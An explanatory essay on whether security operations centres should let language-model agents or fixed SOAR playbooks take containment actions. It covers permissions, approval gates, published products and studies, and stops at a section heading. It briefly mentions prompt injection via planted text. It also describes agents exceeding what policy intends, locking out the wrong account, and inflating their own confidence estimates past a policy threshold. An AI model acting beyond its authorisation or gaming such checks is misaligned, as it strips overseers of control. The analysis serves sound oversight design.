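# Delegating incident response to language-model agents or to fixed SOAR playbooks

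## Playbooks, language-model agents and the actions they control

Incident response is the work of stopping an attack on an organisation's computers and repairing the damage. A large organisation usually assigns this work to its security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for attacks. For years, SOCs have handed parts of the job to playbooks, which are workflows of conditions and actions that people write before an incident and software executes as written. This software is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response, and it connects the playbook to the organisation's other security tools. More recently, vendors have begun to sell agents for the same job. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, choosing which tool to call next based on what it has read so far.

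Playbooks and agents can take the same actions, such as locking an employee out of her account or cutting her laptop off from the network. People decide what a playbook will do weeks or months ahead, whereas an agent's language model chooses what to do during the incident.

### A suspicious login

In a hypothetical case, someone signs in from Lisbon to the work email of a finance employee at a company in Leeds. The sign-in happens at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, with the correct password, on a phone the company has no record of. The sign-in service logs the account, time, network address and device. These records are telemetry, which includes the logs, alerts, measurements and traces that systems record about themselves.

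A large organisation produces far more telemetry than people can read, so a security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects it in one place. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from Australia's national cyber security agency, explains that the platform compares the records with a baseline of ordinary activity and a set of rules, and raises an alert when something does not fit. For example, a login from a new country on an unknown device can trigger an alert.

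The employee may be travelling with a new phone, which would make the alert a false positive (an alert about something harmless), or someone may have bought her password. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides a SOC's work into detection, analysis and response, and describes how junior analysts sort incoming alerts and pass the difficult ones to more experienced colleagues. Analysts see so many false positives that they tire and miss real attacks, a problem called alert fatigue. An analyst who picked up this alert would check where the employee normally signs in, whether she is away, and what the account did next. A new mailbox rule that hides messages about invoices would suggest an attack, because fraudsters who take over a mailbox to redirect payments often begin by creating one.

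If the login looks hostile, the analyst can take several response actions, which are changes to a system that stop or repair an attack. Ending the account's open sessions signs everyone out, but a thief who still has the password can sign back in. Forcing a password reset makes the stolen password useless. Disabling the account shuts out everyone, including the employee. If malicious software on her laptop stole the password, the analyst can isolate the laptop, cutting it off from the rest of the network. The analyst can also block the address in Lisbon at the firewall. These actions are all containment, meaning they are meant to stop an attack from spreading. Repair comes afterwards and can be more disruptive. Restoring a server from a backup, for instance, discards whatever people saved on it since the backup.

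Each of these actions does some harm when the alert is false. If the employee runs the payroll and was only checking her email from a hotel, disabling her account at the end of the month can leave several hundred people unpaid.

### The alert handled by a playbook

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) defines a playbook, in its simplest form, as a set of actions that software takes when specific events occur. A playbook for the login in Leeds might run as follows.

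```
WHEN a "suspicious login" alert arrives for account A:

    new_country = login country absent from A's last 90 days of logins
    new_device  = device absent from the company's inventory
    new_rule    = a mailbox rule has appeared on A since the login

    IF new_country AND new_device AND new_rule:
        IF A is on the list of critical accounts:
            HOLD for the on-call analyst's approval
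            on refusal, or after 15 minutes without an answer:
                page the duty manager and STOP
        end A's sessions; disable A; open a ticket
    ELSE IF new_country OR new_device:
        put the alert in the analysts' queue
    ELSE:
        close the alert as a false positive
```

The first line is the trigger. Three lookups follow, and each fetches a fact from another system and reduces it to yes or no. The conditions sort the case by those answers. The line beginning with HOLD is an approval gate, where the software holds an action until an authorised person approves it. The response actions are ending the sessions and disabling the account.

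Three yes-or-no answers make eight possible cases, and a reviewer can check them all on paper. One leads to containment, five to the analysts' queue and two to a closed alert. The reviewer may well object to closing the alert when the country and device are familiar but a new mailbox rule has appeared, because an intruder working through the employee's own laptop would produce the same pattern. Adding one line would fix this, and the team can discuss and test the change before the playbook is used in a real attack.

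Only the listed lookups can affect the outcome, and none of them checks the employee's calendar. Even if she told the help desk on Friday that she was flying to Lisbon with a new phone, the playbook will run the same way.

Playbooks need upkeep. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends involving security staff to choose which parts of the response to automate, engineers to build the automation, developers to determine how it affects in-house software, and lawyers or compliance specialists to assess the regulatory consequences. Automated response also made unattended mistakes before language models were put in charge of it. The directorate's guide warns that a badly configured or neglected SOAR platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an incident and isolate the people or machines involved.

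### The same alert handled by an agent

An agent needs instructions written in ordinary prose, a set of tools, and a program that runs the loop. For this alert, the instructions might tell the model to find out whether the employee made the login. If it was confident that she did not, it would end the sessions and disable the account, but ask an analyst first if the account was critical. If the evidence was unclear, it would report to an analyst. Each tool is a small conventional program with a name, a description and inputs. This agent might have tools to search login records, read mailbox rules, look at a calendar, search help-desk tickets, message an analyst, end sessions and disable an account.

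The program starts the loop by sending the model its instructions, descriptions of the tools and the alert. The model returns either a request to call a tool with specific inputs or a final report. For a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to everything the model has read so far, and sends it all back. The loop ends when the model returns a report or the program reaches its step limit. The model can act on the email system, or anything else, only through the program, so the program can apply fixed checks to the agent's actions, such as a closed action list.

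*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement to advances from 2020 onwards, when researchers enabled language models to retrieve documents and use tools, turning text generators into systems that act over many steps. National agencies now use much the same definition. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with allied agencies, describes a language model as the core of an agent and adds that the agent inherits the model's weaknesses.

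For the login in Leeds, the agent might first search the login records and find only English addresses. It might then check the calendar, which lists a conference in Lisbon that week, and the help-desk tickets, where the employee reported a replacement phone on Friday. In the mailbox, it finds a new rule, created four minutes after the login, that moves any message containing the word "invoice" into a folder she never opens. The calendar and the ticket would explain the country and the phone, but not the rule.

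The model then chooses what to do. It could request the tool that disables the account, end only the sessions, or message an analyst and stop there. The playbook would have reduced the same facts to three yes answers and gone to the approval gate or straight to containment. The agent has more information, and the calendar and the ticket could save the employee from a needless lockout if she created the mailbox rule herself. But nobody decided beforehand that a conference should count in her favour, or how heavily the rule should weigh against it. Some of what the agent reads also comes from outsiders, who can plant text that the model may treat as an instruction (prompt injection).

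The two designs can also be combined. *Toward Robust Security Orchestration and Automated Response in Security Operations Centers* (2025), by researchers at Pusan National University and the company SmartM2M, argues that large playbooks are hard to maintain and too rigid for complicated logic. It proposes agents that write a new workflow, in code, for each event. The workflow resembles a playbook, but the model writes it after the alert arrives. A more cautious combination gives an agent existing playbooks as tools, so the model chooses which playbook to run, but people have already set the steps inside it.

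### Summarising, recommending and acting

"AI in the SOC" covers at least three uses of a language model, with very different risks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists all three as ways to help with response. A model can combine alerts, logs and other evidence into a coherent explanation of the incident. It can propose containment for uncertain cases, for human responders to review. It can also run several playbooks across simultaneous incidents, with human oversight for high-impact decisions.

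Summarising an incident doesn't change any system. A poor summary of the login in Leeds may mislead the analyst, but the account stays as it was until she acts. Recommending actions brings the model closer to taking them. Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security staff, has a guided response feature that offers containment and other steps as buttons for a person to press. The consultancy BDO sells a similar managed service. BDO's *Advancing AI Powered SecOps* says that analysts open a ticket that already contains the likely scope of the problem and a proposed response, then decide what to do.

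In the third use, the model's output triggers the action directly. Only this use gives the agent response authority, meaning permission to carry out response actions without asking a person first. In practice, recommending can differ little from acting. An analyst who approves forty proposals an hour is not examining each of them, and the Australian Signals Directorate names both overreliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. But a person with the power to refuse can still stop a plainly wrong proposal, and can be asked later why an account was disabled.

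The permissions on the agent's own account are the surest way to tell which use a product belongs to. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, for example, starts by itself when a relevant alert arrives, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. For alerts about user identities, such as an account that an attacker has broken into by guessing passwords, it needs permission to read security data and manage alerts. Those permissions do not let it disable an account. If it concludes that the threat is real, the incident stays open for an analyst to take further.

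However, the agent closes alerts without human approval when it judges them to be false. Closing an alert does not change any account or machine, so it is not a response action, but a wrong verdict could leave an intruder in the mailbox with no analyst investigating. The agent also replaces a fixed rule for emails that employees report as suspicious. The setup instructions require customers to turn off the built-in rule that resolves these alerts automatically, because the agent does not examine alerts that a rule has already resolved.

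### What products allow in 2026

Some products go further and contain attacks unattended. The closest match to the login in Leeds is a product from Blackpoint Cyber, which runs security monitoring for IT service providers and their clients. In July 2026 it released what it calls an AI SOC Agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the product acts on patterns such as suspicious logins and inbox rules once its confidence passes a threshold. It suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and logs its reasoning. Anything below the threshold goes to a human analyst. The company reports an average containment time of under two minutes and a fastest time of 21 seconds.

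This is plainly response authority, but it is less clear whether a language model exercises it. Blackpoint describes a machine-learning filter that separates threats from noise and a model trained on its analysts' past decisions, and either could be built without a language model. The marketing figures also deserve some caution, because *The Clock Is Ticking* refers to training on data from millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, while the company's press release from the same day refers to nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026).

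In September 2026, CrowdStrike, one of the largest security vendors, announced a workspace where customers can build agents and workflows and set each workflow's autonomy, from requiring human approval to fully autonomous execution (CrowdStrike, 2026). Its investigating agents can also prepare response actions for an analyst to approve. The announcement covers both current and unreleased features, so it is better evidence of the company's plans than of what its customers were using that month.

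Microsoft's newest system, Project Perception, falls between these approaches. Futurum's *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* reported that it entered public preview in August 2026, with separate classes of agents to look for weaknesses, investigate and take corrective action. Microsoft promises that the agents ask for approval before "critical actions" and that the system logs every action. Much then depends on which actions count as critical, and this can change with timing. Disabling a payroll clerk's account is trivial on most days of the month but may be critical just before payday.

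Unattended containment predates these companies' language-model agents. Microsoft introduced automatic attack disruption in 2023 to stop attacks in progress, including ransomware and the takeover of business mailboxes, and Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes it isolating computers and disabling compromised accounts. Customers can now also buy a language model that selects the action, with a setting for how much human approval it requires.

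Official advice on that setting is more cautious than the sales material. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the joint guidance on agentic AI calls for human approval of actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to widen an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. But on 3 December 2026, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was urging faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, along with tighter access controls and "advance authorization".

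Even the cautious advice doesn't settle how to handle the login in Leeds. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and in the next item would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Disabling one account fits both descriptions, because it changes the state of a system and an administrator can reverse it in a minute. Re-enabling the account doesn't undo the harm if the employee missed a payroll run in the meantime.

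## Deciding in advance and deciding during the incident

Letting software disable the account in Leeds by itself involves two separate decisions. The company has to allow the software to disable accounts at all, and a person or a program has to decide to disable this particular account at this time.

Response authority has two parts, permission and choice. Permission is the set of response actions a system may take without asking a person first. Choice is the decision to take one of those actions against a particular account or machine.

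The playbook and the agent both have permission to lock the account, but only the agent decides during the incident whether to do so. The people who wrote the playbook decided weeks earlier which three facts together justify a lockout, so the software only has to check for them. The agent has to make that decision itself because nobody specified what evidence is enough to conclude that the employee did not log in.

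People make a choice in advance if they settle, before the incident, which facts matter and what action follows from them. If anything is left to weigh once the facts are known, the person or agent that weighs it makes the choice during the incident.

### What a permission covers

Human responders who have permission to act usually also choose when to act, which may be why older guidance treats authority as a single thing. CMU/SEI (2003), a handbook for response teams published by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, grades a team's authority over the people it serves as full, shared or none. Its example is a new patch for a flaw that lets intruders take over a machine. A team with full authority can order everyone off the network until they have installed the patch and disconnect anyone who refuses, and the same team judges when to do so. A team with shared authority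 can press people to disconnect and help them do it. A team with no authority can only give advice.

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) recommends that executives sign a charter setting out what a SOC has the authority to do. It also recommends giving responders enough structure to be consistent and enough freedom to choose what to do based on intuition and experience.

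People can write a much narrower permission for software. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a scoped grant can limit the resources, operations, arguments (the inputs to a command), time and purpose, and can specify whether the recipient may pass the authority on. In Leeds, the agent might have permission to disable accounts in the company's email system, except those on the critical list, for one hour after a suspicious-login alert. Granting access to the whole email administration tool would be too broad, because a tool that can disable an account can often delete one too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends defining access by specific operations.

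In practice, an agent's permissions are the ones the systems enforce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, notes that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation. For example, company policy might put the payroll clerk's account off limits while the agent's credentials still allow it to disable that account.

Even with tight permissions, an agent still has to choose when to use them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which discusses attacks on agents that can isolate machines or revoke credentials, observes that an action can be formally authorised and still violate what the organisation wanted. An agent could do this by locking out the payroll clerk on payday because she logged in from a conference.

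People can take back some of the choice from an agent by attaching conditions to its permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this conditional delegation, in which the recipient can use its authority only when specified conditions hold. Suppose the email system let the agent disable an account only if the country, the device and the mailbox rule were all new. The agent could still decline to disable the account when all three were new, whereas a playbook with the same conditions would always disable it.

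Researchers have put more work into building agents than into limiting their authority. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*. They concluded that researchers had built agents able to act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

### Counting the paths

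The Leeds playbook has three yes-or-no questions, which give eight paths, few enough for its writers to decide for each one whether it justifies a lockout.

For the agent, leave out the tool that messages an analyst. Six tools remain: four that look things up, one that ends sessions and one that disables an account. Suppose the program allows fifteen steps. At each step the model can call any of the six tools, including one it has already used, so the number of possible sequences is

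6¹⁵ = 470,184,984,576, or about 4.7 × 10¹¹.

An agent that chooses among six actions at each step can make about 4.7 × 10¹¹ different sequences of fifteen calls, or about 5.6 × 10¹¹ if runs that stop early are included. A program that checked a thousand sequences a second would need about fifteen years to check all the fifteen-call sequences. These counts leave out targets. If the agent could aim each call at any of 1,000 employees, every step would offer 6,000 options, and there would be about 4.7 × 10⁵⁶ sequences of fifteen calls.

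These numbers can make the agent's range of action look wider than it is. Most of the sequences are pointless, such as fifteen calendar searches in a row, and many differ only in the order in which the agent reads the same records. The agent's permission can be stated briefly because there are only four possible results for any one account: the agent ends the sessions, disables the account, does both or does neither.

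The number of routes to those four results grows fast. There are even more routes than sequences, because the tools return text rather than yes or no. A help-desk ticket might mention a new phone, an old one left on a train, or a caller who couldn't answer the security questions. The agent's owners cannot consider every route beforehand and decide which ones justify a lockout, so they leave the choice to the model.

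A playbook can also have too many cases for a person to review. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases, so twenty conditions produce 1,048,576. A program could list them all in under twenty minutes at the same rate of a thousand per second, but no person would read them all. Still, people wrote every condition and attached every action. The number of cases indicates how hard a design is to check, but it doesn't determine who made the choice.

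### Rules and discretion

Legal scholars and economists have long studied a similar division between rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decided in advance how fast is too fast, while a ban on dangerous driving is a standard, which leaves a court some discretion to decide afterwards what was dangerous. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the difference as whether a law is given its content before or after people act. Containment fits this analysis quite well, because the login is the conduct, and the playbook or the agent then evaluates it and imposes the consequence.

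Kaplow found that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. Because an organisation creates a rule once but has to interpret a standard every time it applies it, rules are usually cheaper for common events and standards for rare ones.

Suppose a SOC playbook takes 60 hours to write, review and test, and then runs without taking up anyone's time. Written guidance for analysts takes 10 hours to prepare, but an analyst who follows it spends 15 minutes on each alert. The playbook makes up for its extra 50 hours of preparation after 200 alerts. A large company may see that many suspicious logins fairly quickly, but it may never see 200 cases of an intruder tampering with the backup system.

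An agent changes this calculation by reducing the time an analyst spends judging each alert. If an analyst spends three minutes checking the agent's report instead of fifteen investigating, and the agent's instructions also take 10 hours to write, the playbook must handle 1,000 alerts to recover the extra time spent writing it. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* similarly argues that as computers get better at legal search and prediction, people can forecast more easily how a standard will apply to them, so standards lose some of their disadvantage against fixed rules.

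But that argument depends on the forecasting, and an agent in a SOC doesn't give forecasts to the people it may lock out. Kaplow's other main point was that people follow the law more closely when they can easily work out how it applies to them. If the company tells its staff that an unregistered phone counts against a login, the finance employee can register hers before she flies to Lisbon. If an agent makes the decision, she has to guess what evidence will lead it to allow her login.

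Rules and standards also go wrong in different ways. A rule can be overinclusive, catching harmless cases, or underinclusive, missing harmful ones. The Leeds playbook is both. It would lock out a traveller with a new phone who had made her own mailbox rule, and it would miss the intruder on the employee's own laptop. Its authors made these mistakes before any incident, and the playbook will repeat them until someone edits it. Under a standard, the typical error is misjudging one case. Even with sensible instructions, the agent might give too much weight to the conference in the calendar and leave a thief with access to the mailbox.

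Playbooks and agents can each be crude or subtle. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a command is from when someone supplies the detail. The playbook could include checks of the calendar and help-desk tickets, which would keep some travellers from being locked out. An agent instructed to disable any account with a foreign login would be cruder than the playbook it replaced.

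Playbook authors can't write detailed instructions for situations they haven't thought of. Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts, which cannot specify every contingency, so it matters who decides the cases a contract leaves out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this work to AI systems that support managers' decisions. In a playbook, the last ELSE line covers all remaining cases, and in Leeds it closes the alert. The playbook's authors have therefore decided the unforeseen cases without having looked at them, whereas an agent decides them as they come up.

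The comparison with law is weaker once the decision is made. Courts give reasons, higher courts can reverse them, and earlier rulings guide later ones, so a standard gradually becomes more specific. The agent's decision on the Lisbon login doesn't affect the next case unless someone arranges for the agent to read it. The lockout also takes effect before the employee can appeal.

### Four designs that are hard to place

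Many systems fall between the Leeds playbook and the Leeds agent. One common design is a playbook that uses a single language model. When an employee reports an email, the model labels it as phishing or harmless. If the label is phishing, the playbook deletes every copy and resets the password of anyone who clicked the link. People wrote both paths in advance, but they did not settle what makes an email phishing. Because the response depends only on the label, the model decides during the incident which path the playbook follows, though it cannot choose the actions in either path.

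*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes the same kind of delegation in supply chains, where organisations hand over authority when a system interprets and prioritises information, as well as when it selects actions. Adding conditions to the playbook would reduce the model's share of the decision. If the playbook also required the link to lead to a blocklisted site, the model could prevent a password reset but could not cause one by itself.

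If a model writes a playbook, people review it, and it then runs unchanged, it is still a playbook because everything is settled before the incident. Whether the reviewers made the choice depends on how they reviewed it. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. Managers who sign off a system's list of options may keep only formal authority. Someone who approves a 300-line playbook in five minutes is in much the same position, and the model has in effect made the choice.

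It made that choice in advance, though, so a more careful colleague can read the same 300 lines next week and correct them. The system in *Toward Robust Security Orchestration and Automated Response in Security Operations Centers* generates and runs a workflow for each event, which leaves no such interval for correction. Unless a person reviews the code before it runs, the model makes the choice during the incident.

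When an agent may only start approved playbooks, people have chosen and approved every step in advance, and the agent chooses during the incident which playbook to run, when, and against whom. If it can pick one of five playbooks, it has six options for a given account, including doing nothing. How much the agent decides depends on what is in the playbooks. If the Leeds playbook keeps its three conditions, the agent can start it but cannot use it to lock out an employee whose phone is familiar. If the team has cut the playbook down to "end sessions, disable account", the agent decides everything the conditions used to determine.

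Some designs restrict the agent with a formula as well. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, describe a system that assembles its response from named actions, such as revoking a session or restricting privileges. It sends high-impact plans to analysts and is designed to run lower-risk ones unattended. To rank the actions, it calculates

score = (α × containment) − (β × business impact),

where people set the weights α and β to reflect how much disruption they will tolerate. In the demonstration, a finance employee's workstation makes an unusual access request involving a database server that she has never used. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, isolating the workstation scores 0.599 (containment 0.92, impact 0.15) and disabling her account scores 0.498 (containment 0.84, impact 0.30).

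Isolation has both the higher containment value and the lower impact, so it ranks above disabling the account whatever positive weights are used. The choice between the two actions was therefore made by whoever or whatever produced the four estimates of containment value and impact, not by the people who set the weights in advance.

The last design has no language model. A statistical detector takes ten measurements from each laptop, such as how many files it has changed in the past minute, combines them into a score between 0 and 1, and isolates the laptop if the score is above 0.95. The vendor's engineers picked the measurements and derived the formula from past attacks, and the SOC set the threshold. Nothing is left to weigh during the incident, so the vendor and the SOC made the choice in advance. Blackpoint's product, which suspends accounts once its confidence passes a threshold, may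 work similarly.

The SOC sets the threshold without considering individual cases. Ten measurements with ten levels each produce ten billion combinations, and each combination has a fixed answer that no person has read. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett predict laws of this kind, in which lawmakers set a goal and machines translate it into an enormous catalogue of simple commands. By setting the threshold, the SOC accepts a certain rate of mistakes, but it doesn't choose which laptops they will affect.

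People decide more in advance for the detector than for the agent. For the detector, they decide which ten facts matter, which action follows and where the cut-off lies. For the agent, they decide the tools and the goal, and the model chooses which records to read, how to weigh them and what to do. A language model's weights are normally fixed before the incident, so the agent's choices are arguably made in advance too, but people settle fewer of them. The difference is one of degree, and some detectors are closer to the agent than others. If the vendor retrains the detector every night, the threshold stays at 0.95 but the set of laptops above it changes, and the SOC may not know what it has agreed to isolate.

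## The case for letting an agent decide

The main argument for giving agents response authority starts from the cases that playbooks miss. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks take forms that no playbook author foresaw.
2. Outside the conditions its authors wrote, a playbook does nothing or does the wrong thing.
3. People are too slow, or too few, to deal with the cases that playbooks miss.
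4. Agents can deal with those cases well enough.
5. Organisations should therefore let agents take some response actions on their own judgement.

The evidence about playbooks and people is better than the evidence about agents. Researchers have tested agents on recorded incidents, and a telecom operator has described using them on its own network, but the published results don't include how often an agent contained the wrong machine or account.

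### Gaps in playbooks

People who work in SOCs disagree about how much attacks change. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about language models with 25 of them, from 17 organisations. Almost all described a threat that keeps evolving, but one chief information security officer said that attacks had stayed largely the same over the past five to ten years. Both views could be right, because a familiar attack can occur in circumstances that no playbook covers. Taking over a mailbox to redirect invoices is an old fraud, but the Leeds playbook didn't cover the conference, the replacement phone or the help-desk ticket.

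Unfamiliar attacks are hard for language models too, but an agent can look things up and reason about what it finds. For that reason, one interviewed engineer's claim that a model cannot detect a skilled group using private tools, because no data about those tools exists, seems too strong. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in 2020 and an incident involving a software flaw discovered in 2021. From the logs alone, the model proposes isolating the machine. With a published description of the flaw, it proposes specific fixes for that flaw. The agent still depends on someone having published those fixes, but nobody has to add them to a playbook first.

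Even for familiar attacks, people find it hard to write a complete playbook. In *How Ready is Your Ready?*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022) asked 12 security staff at two organisations to write two playbooks each, one for repeated password guessing and one for the misuse of valid credentials. The staff used two common American guides to playbook design. Three outside experts judged that about half of the playbooks lacked the detail needed for real use. One organisation then adopted the best of them, and the researchers watched five of its staff respond to three unannounced exercises in a working SOC. Experienced technicians used the playbooks successfully, but a novice struggled. After the team redesigned the playbooks and the arrangements around them, novices did better in the last exercise.

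The groups were small, and these playbooks were written for people. Gaps like these probably matter more in coded playbooks, because SOAR software can't fill in a vague step as a technician can. But the exercises also suggest that testing and rewriting a playbook could fix them without an agent.

Rewriting a playbook takes expert time, and the organisation's systems keep changing in the meantime. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) cites *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that playbooks are difficult to keep up to date.

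A playbook can handle a case it doesn't cover by passing it to a person, as the Leeds playbook often does. This works if an analyst gets to the queue in time, so gaps in a playbook matter more when analysts are slow to respond.

### Fast attackers and scarce analysts

By 2024, some attackers needed less than 30 minutes to move through a victim's network. Hammar and colleagues note that a delay of a few minutes may let ransomware encrypt systems or spread. If the account in Leeds is critical, the playbook waits 15 minutes for an analyst's approval before paging the duty manager, and by then an attacker who needs 30 minutes is halfway through.

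Figures for defenders look much worse, but they include recovery. The 2025 study by Hammar and colleagues cites an average of 73 days for organisations to respond to an incident and recover from it. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, by Gao, Hammar and Li, cites a survey in which more than 60% of organisations took over 100 days to recover. Much of that time presumably goes on investigating, rebuilding machines and checking that the intruder has gone. An agent that disables an account in seconds instead of half an hour shortens the total by only half an hour. Speed is a good reason to automate containment but a weak one to automate repairs such as restoring a server, which can usually wait for a person.

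A playbook can disable an account in seconds, just as an agent can, so speed is also no reason to prefer an agent. An agent has the advantage only when a case needs both a quick response and a judgement that nobody made beforehand. Even then, the playbook could take the less disruptive step of ending the account's sessions at once. A genuine traveller would have to sign in one extra time, and an analyst might have a few minutes to decide on the lockout.

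The shortage of people is harder to dispute. Hammar and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the world is short of more than four million security experts. The CISOs who spoke to Thurner and colleagues said that the volume of alerts makes automation essential. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, was already using a language model to sort "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. These alerts are similar to the login in Leeds, but an organisation can use a model to sort alerts without also letting it lock accounts.

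### Planning experiments on recorded incidents

The 2026 study by Hammar and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne and Imperial College London, tests whether a language model can plan a response when nobody has written one. Their planner uses a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, that they had trained further on incident data. At each step, the model reads the logs and a description of the network and proposes three candidate actions. For each one, it predicts how much longer the recovery will take afterwards. The planner then scores how closely the three predictions agree:

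consistency = exp(−0.9 × the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean).

The score is 1 when the predictions are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Predictions of 10, 12 and 11 score 0.55. If the score is above 0.9, the planner picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it collects feedback and has the model generate three new candidates. The feedback might come from a security expert or from trying the action on a virtual replica of the network. The threshold is so strict that whole-number predictions must all match, because even 10, 10 and 11 score only 0.82.

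The researchers set the threshold at 0.9 to limit actions that do not shorten the expected recovery, which they call hallucinated actions. They collected 100 sets of candidates in which they had checked by hand that the planner's choice was hallucinated, and chose a threshold high enough to block at least 95% of such choices. They prove that the same limit holds for new cases if they come from the same distribution as the 100. That condition is least safe to assume for attacks that no playbook author foresaw, so the guarantee is weakest in the cases on which the argument for agents depends.

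Hammar and colleagues tested the planner against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on 25 incidents from four public collections of attack logs. An incident counted as over when the responders had contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored services. The planner needed an average of 12.02 actions, about 26% fewer than the 16.21 needed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next best. The three models it was compared with date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them, so the gap may be different with current models.

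The planner's checks helped, since the probability of a hallucinated action rose from 0.02 to 0.06 when the researchers removed its ability to hold back. But holding back also led the planner to request feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

The study measured plan length in actions, not minutes, and no action was run on a live system. It also measured the percentage of ineffective actions, which is more useful to a SOC than plan length. But that percentage treats patching a nonexistent flaw the same as shutting down an unrelated server, although the patch wastes an afternoon and the shutdown could stop a business from trading. A SOC deciding whether to give an agent response authority would want to know how many of the ineffective actions were disruptive.

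The study also leaves open whether the planner is better than a playbook, because the researchers did not run a playbook on any of the 25 incidents. In an appendix, they argue that their planner doesn't depend on experts to configure it, that its actions are more precise, and that its plans run to two or three pages, while playbooks often exceed 40. The playbooks they mean are documents, not SOAR code, and they describe both these playbooks and the planner as support for a human operator's decisions. The planner also needed some expertise, because the researchers wrote the correct response plans for the test by hand and checked the 100 calibration cases themselves.

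Two related studies report similar gains. In 2025, Hammar and colleagues published a method using a model trained on data from 68,000 incidents, which recovered up to 22% faster than leading general-purpose models. Gao and colleagues, who report recovery up to 23% faster than leading models, added a step in which the agent predicts the next alerts. If the real alerts differ, it revises its guess about the attacker's tactics and plans again. This step fits the case for agents because it lets the plan change when the attack does something unexpected. However, Kim Hammar is an author of all three studies and all three use models of the same size, so they are closer to one line of research than to three independent confirmations.

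### Agents in a telecom operator's network

Agents have also worked on a live network. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system protecting a large telecom operator's 5G core, the central equipment that manages a mobile network's connections and carries its traffic. Its author, Willem Berroubache, is a security architect who helped build the system. His *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (CNCF, 2026) places the work at Orange Innovation, part of the French telecom company Orange.

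A conventional anomaly detector examines the telemetry first and passes only unusual samples to the agents. One agent classifies the event. Others then write a detection rule that would have caught it earlier and propose a containment action. A reviewer agent submits each proposal to policy code that people wrote and tested in advance. The code approves the proposal, rejects it or sends it to an analyst.

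Berroubache's published example policy lets containment run unattended only if it is reversible, would affect no more than 0.2% of customer traffic and the agent's confidence is at least 0.9. Actions on equipment on a sensitive list always go to an analyst. The policy is fixed, but the agent proposing the action estimates both the traffic affected and its own confidence. An agent that badly misjudges an attack could therefore also produce estimates that allow its response to run unattended.

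The system cut average detection and response times by about 40% each compared with the operator's previous system on the same types of incident. Agents generated more than 80 detection rules, and the human time needed per new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. Berroubache acknowledges that these figures come from internal measurements. It is unclear how fully the system was in use, since CNCF described it in June 2026 as in active development with a rollout under way, while the July InfoQ article calls it a current production pattern.

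Neither article reports how many containment actions were wrong, or how many ran without an analyst. The operator seems to have at least some of this data, because CNCF describes monitoring that records how often the reviewer executes, rejects and escalates proposals. Those counts would not show whether an executed action was right. Berroubache says in InfoQ that he would now add a separate check after each action to confirm that it had the expected effect. Without that check, a wrong isolation that nobody complained about could be mistaken for a quick response.

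The 40% improvement is for the whole system, so some of it may come from the anomaly detector or the new detection rules rather than from letting agents choose response actions. The drop from three hours to 15 minutes is in the time taken to write rules, which people can inspect and correct before the next attack. This is good evidence for using agents to help make decisions in advance, but little evidence of how well they decide during an incident.

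Berroubache himself rejects the simplest form of delegation, letting one large model read the telemetry and trigger isolation directly, because he considers such a model too variable for decisions that can take production equipment offline. The deployment therefore supports giving agents authority within fixed limits, if the operator has the staff to write and maintain them.

### What practitioners would hand over

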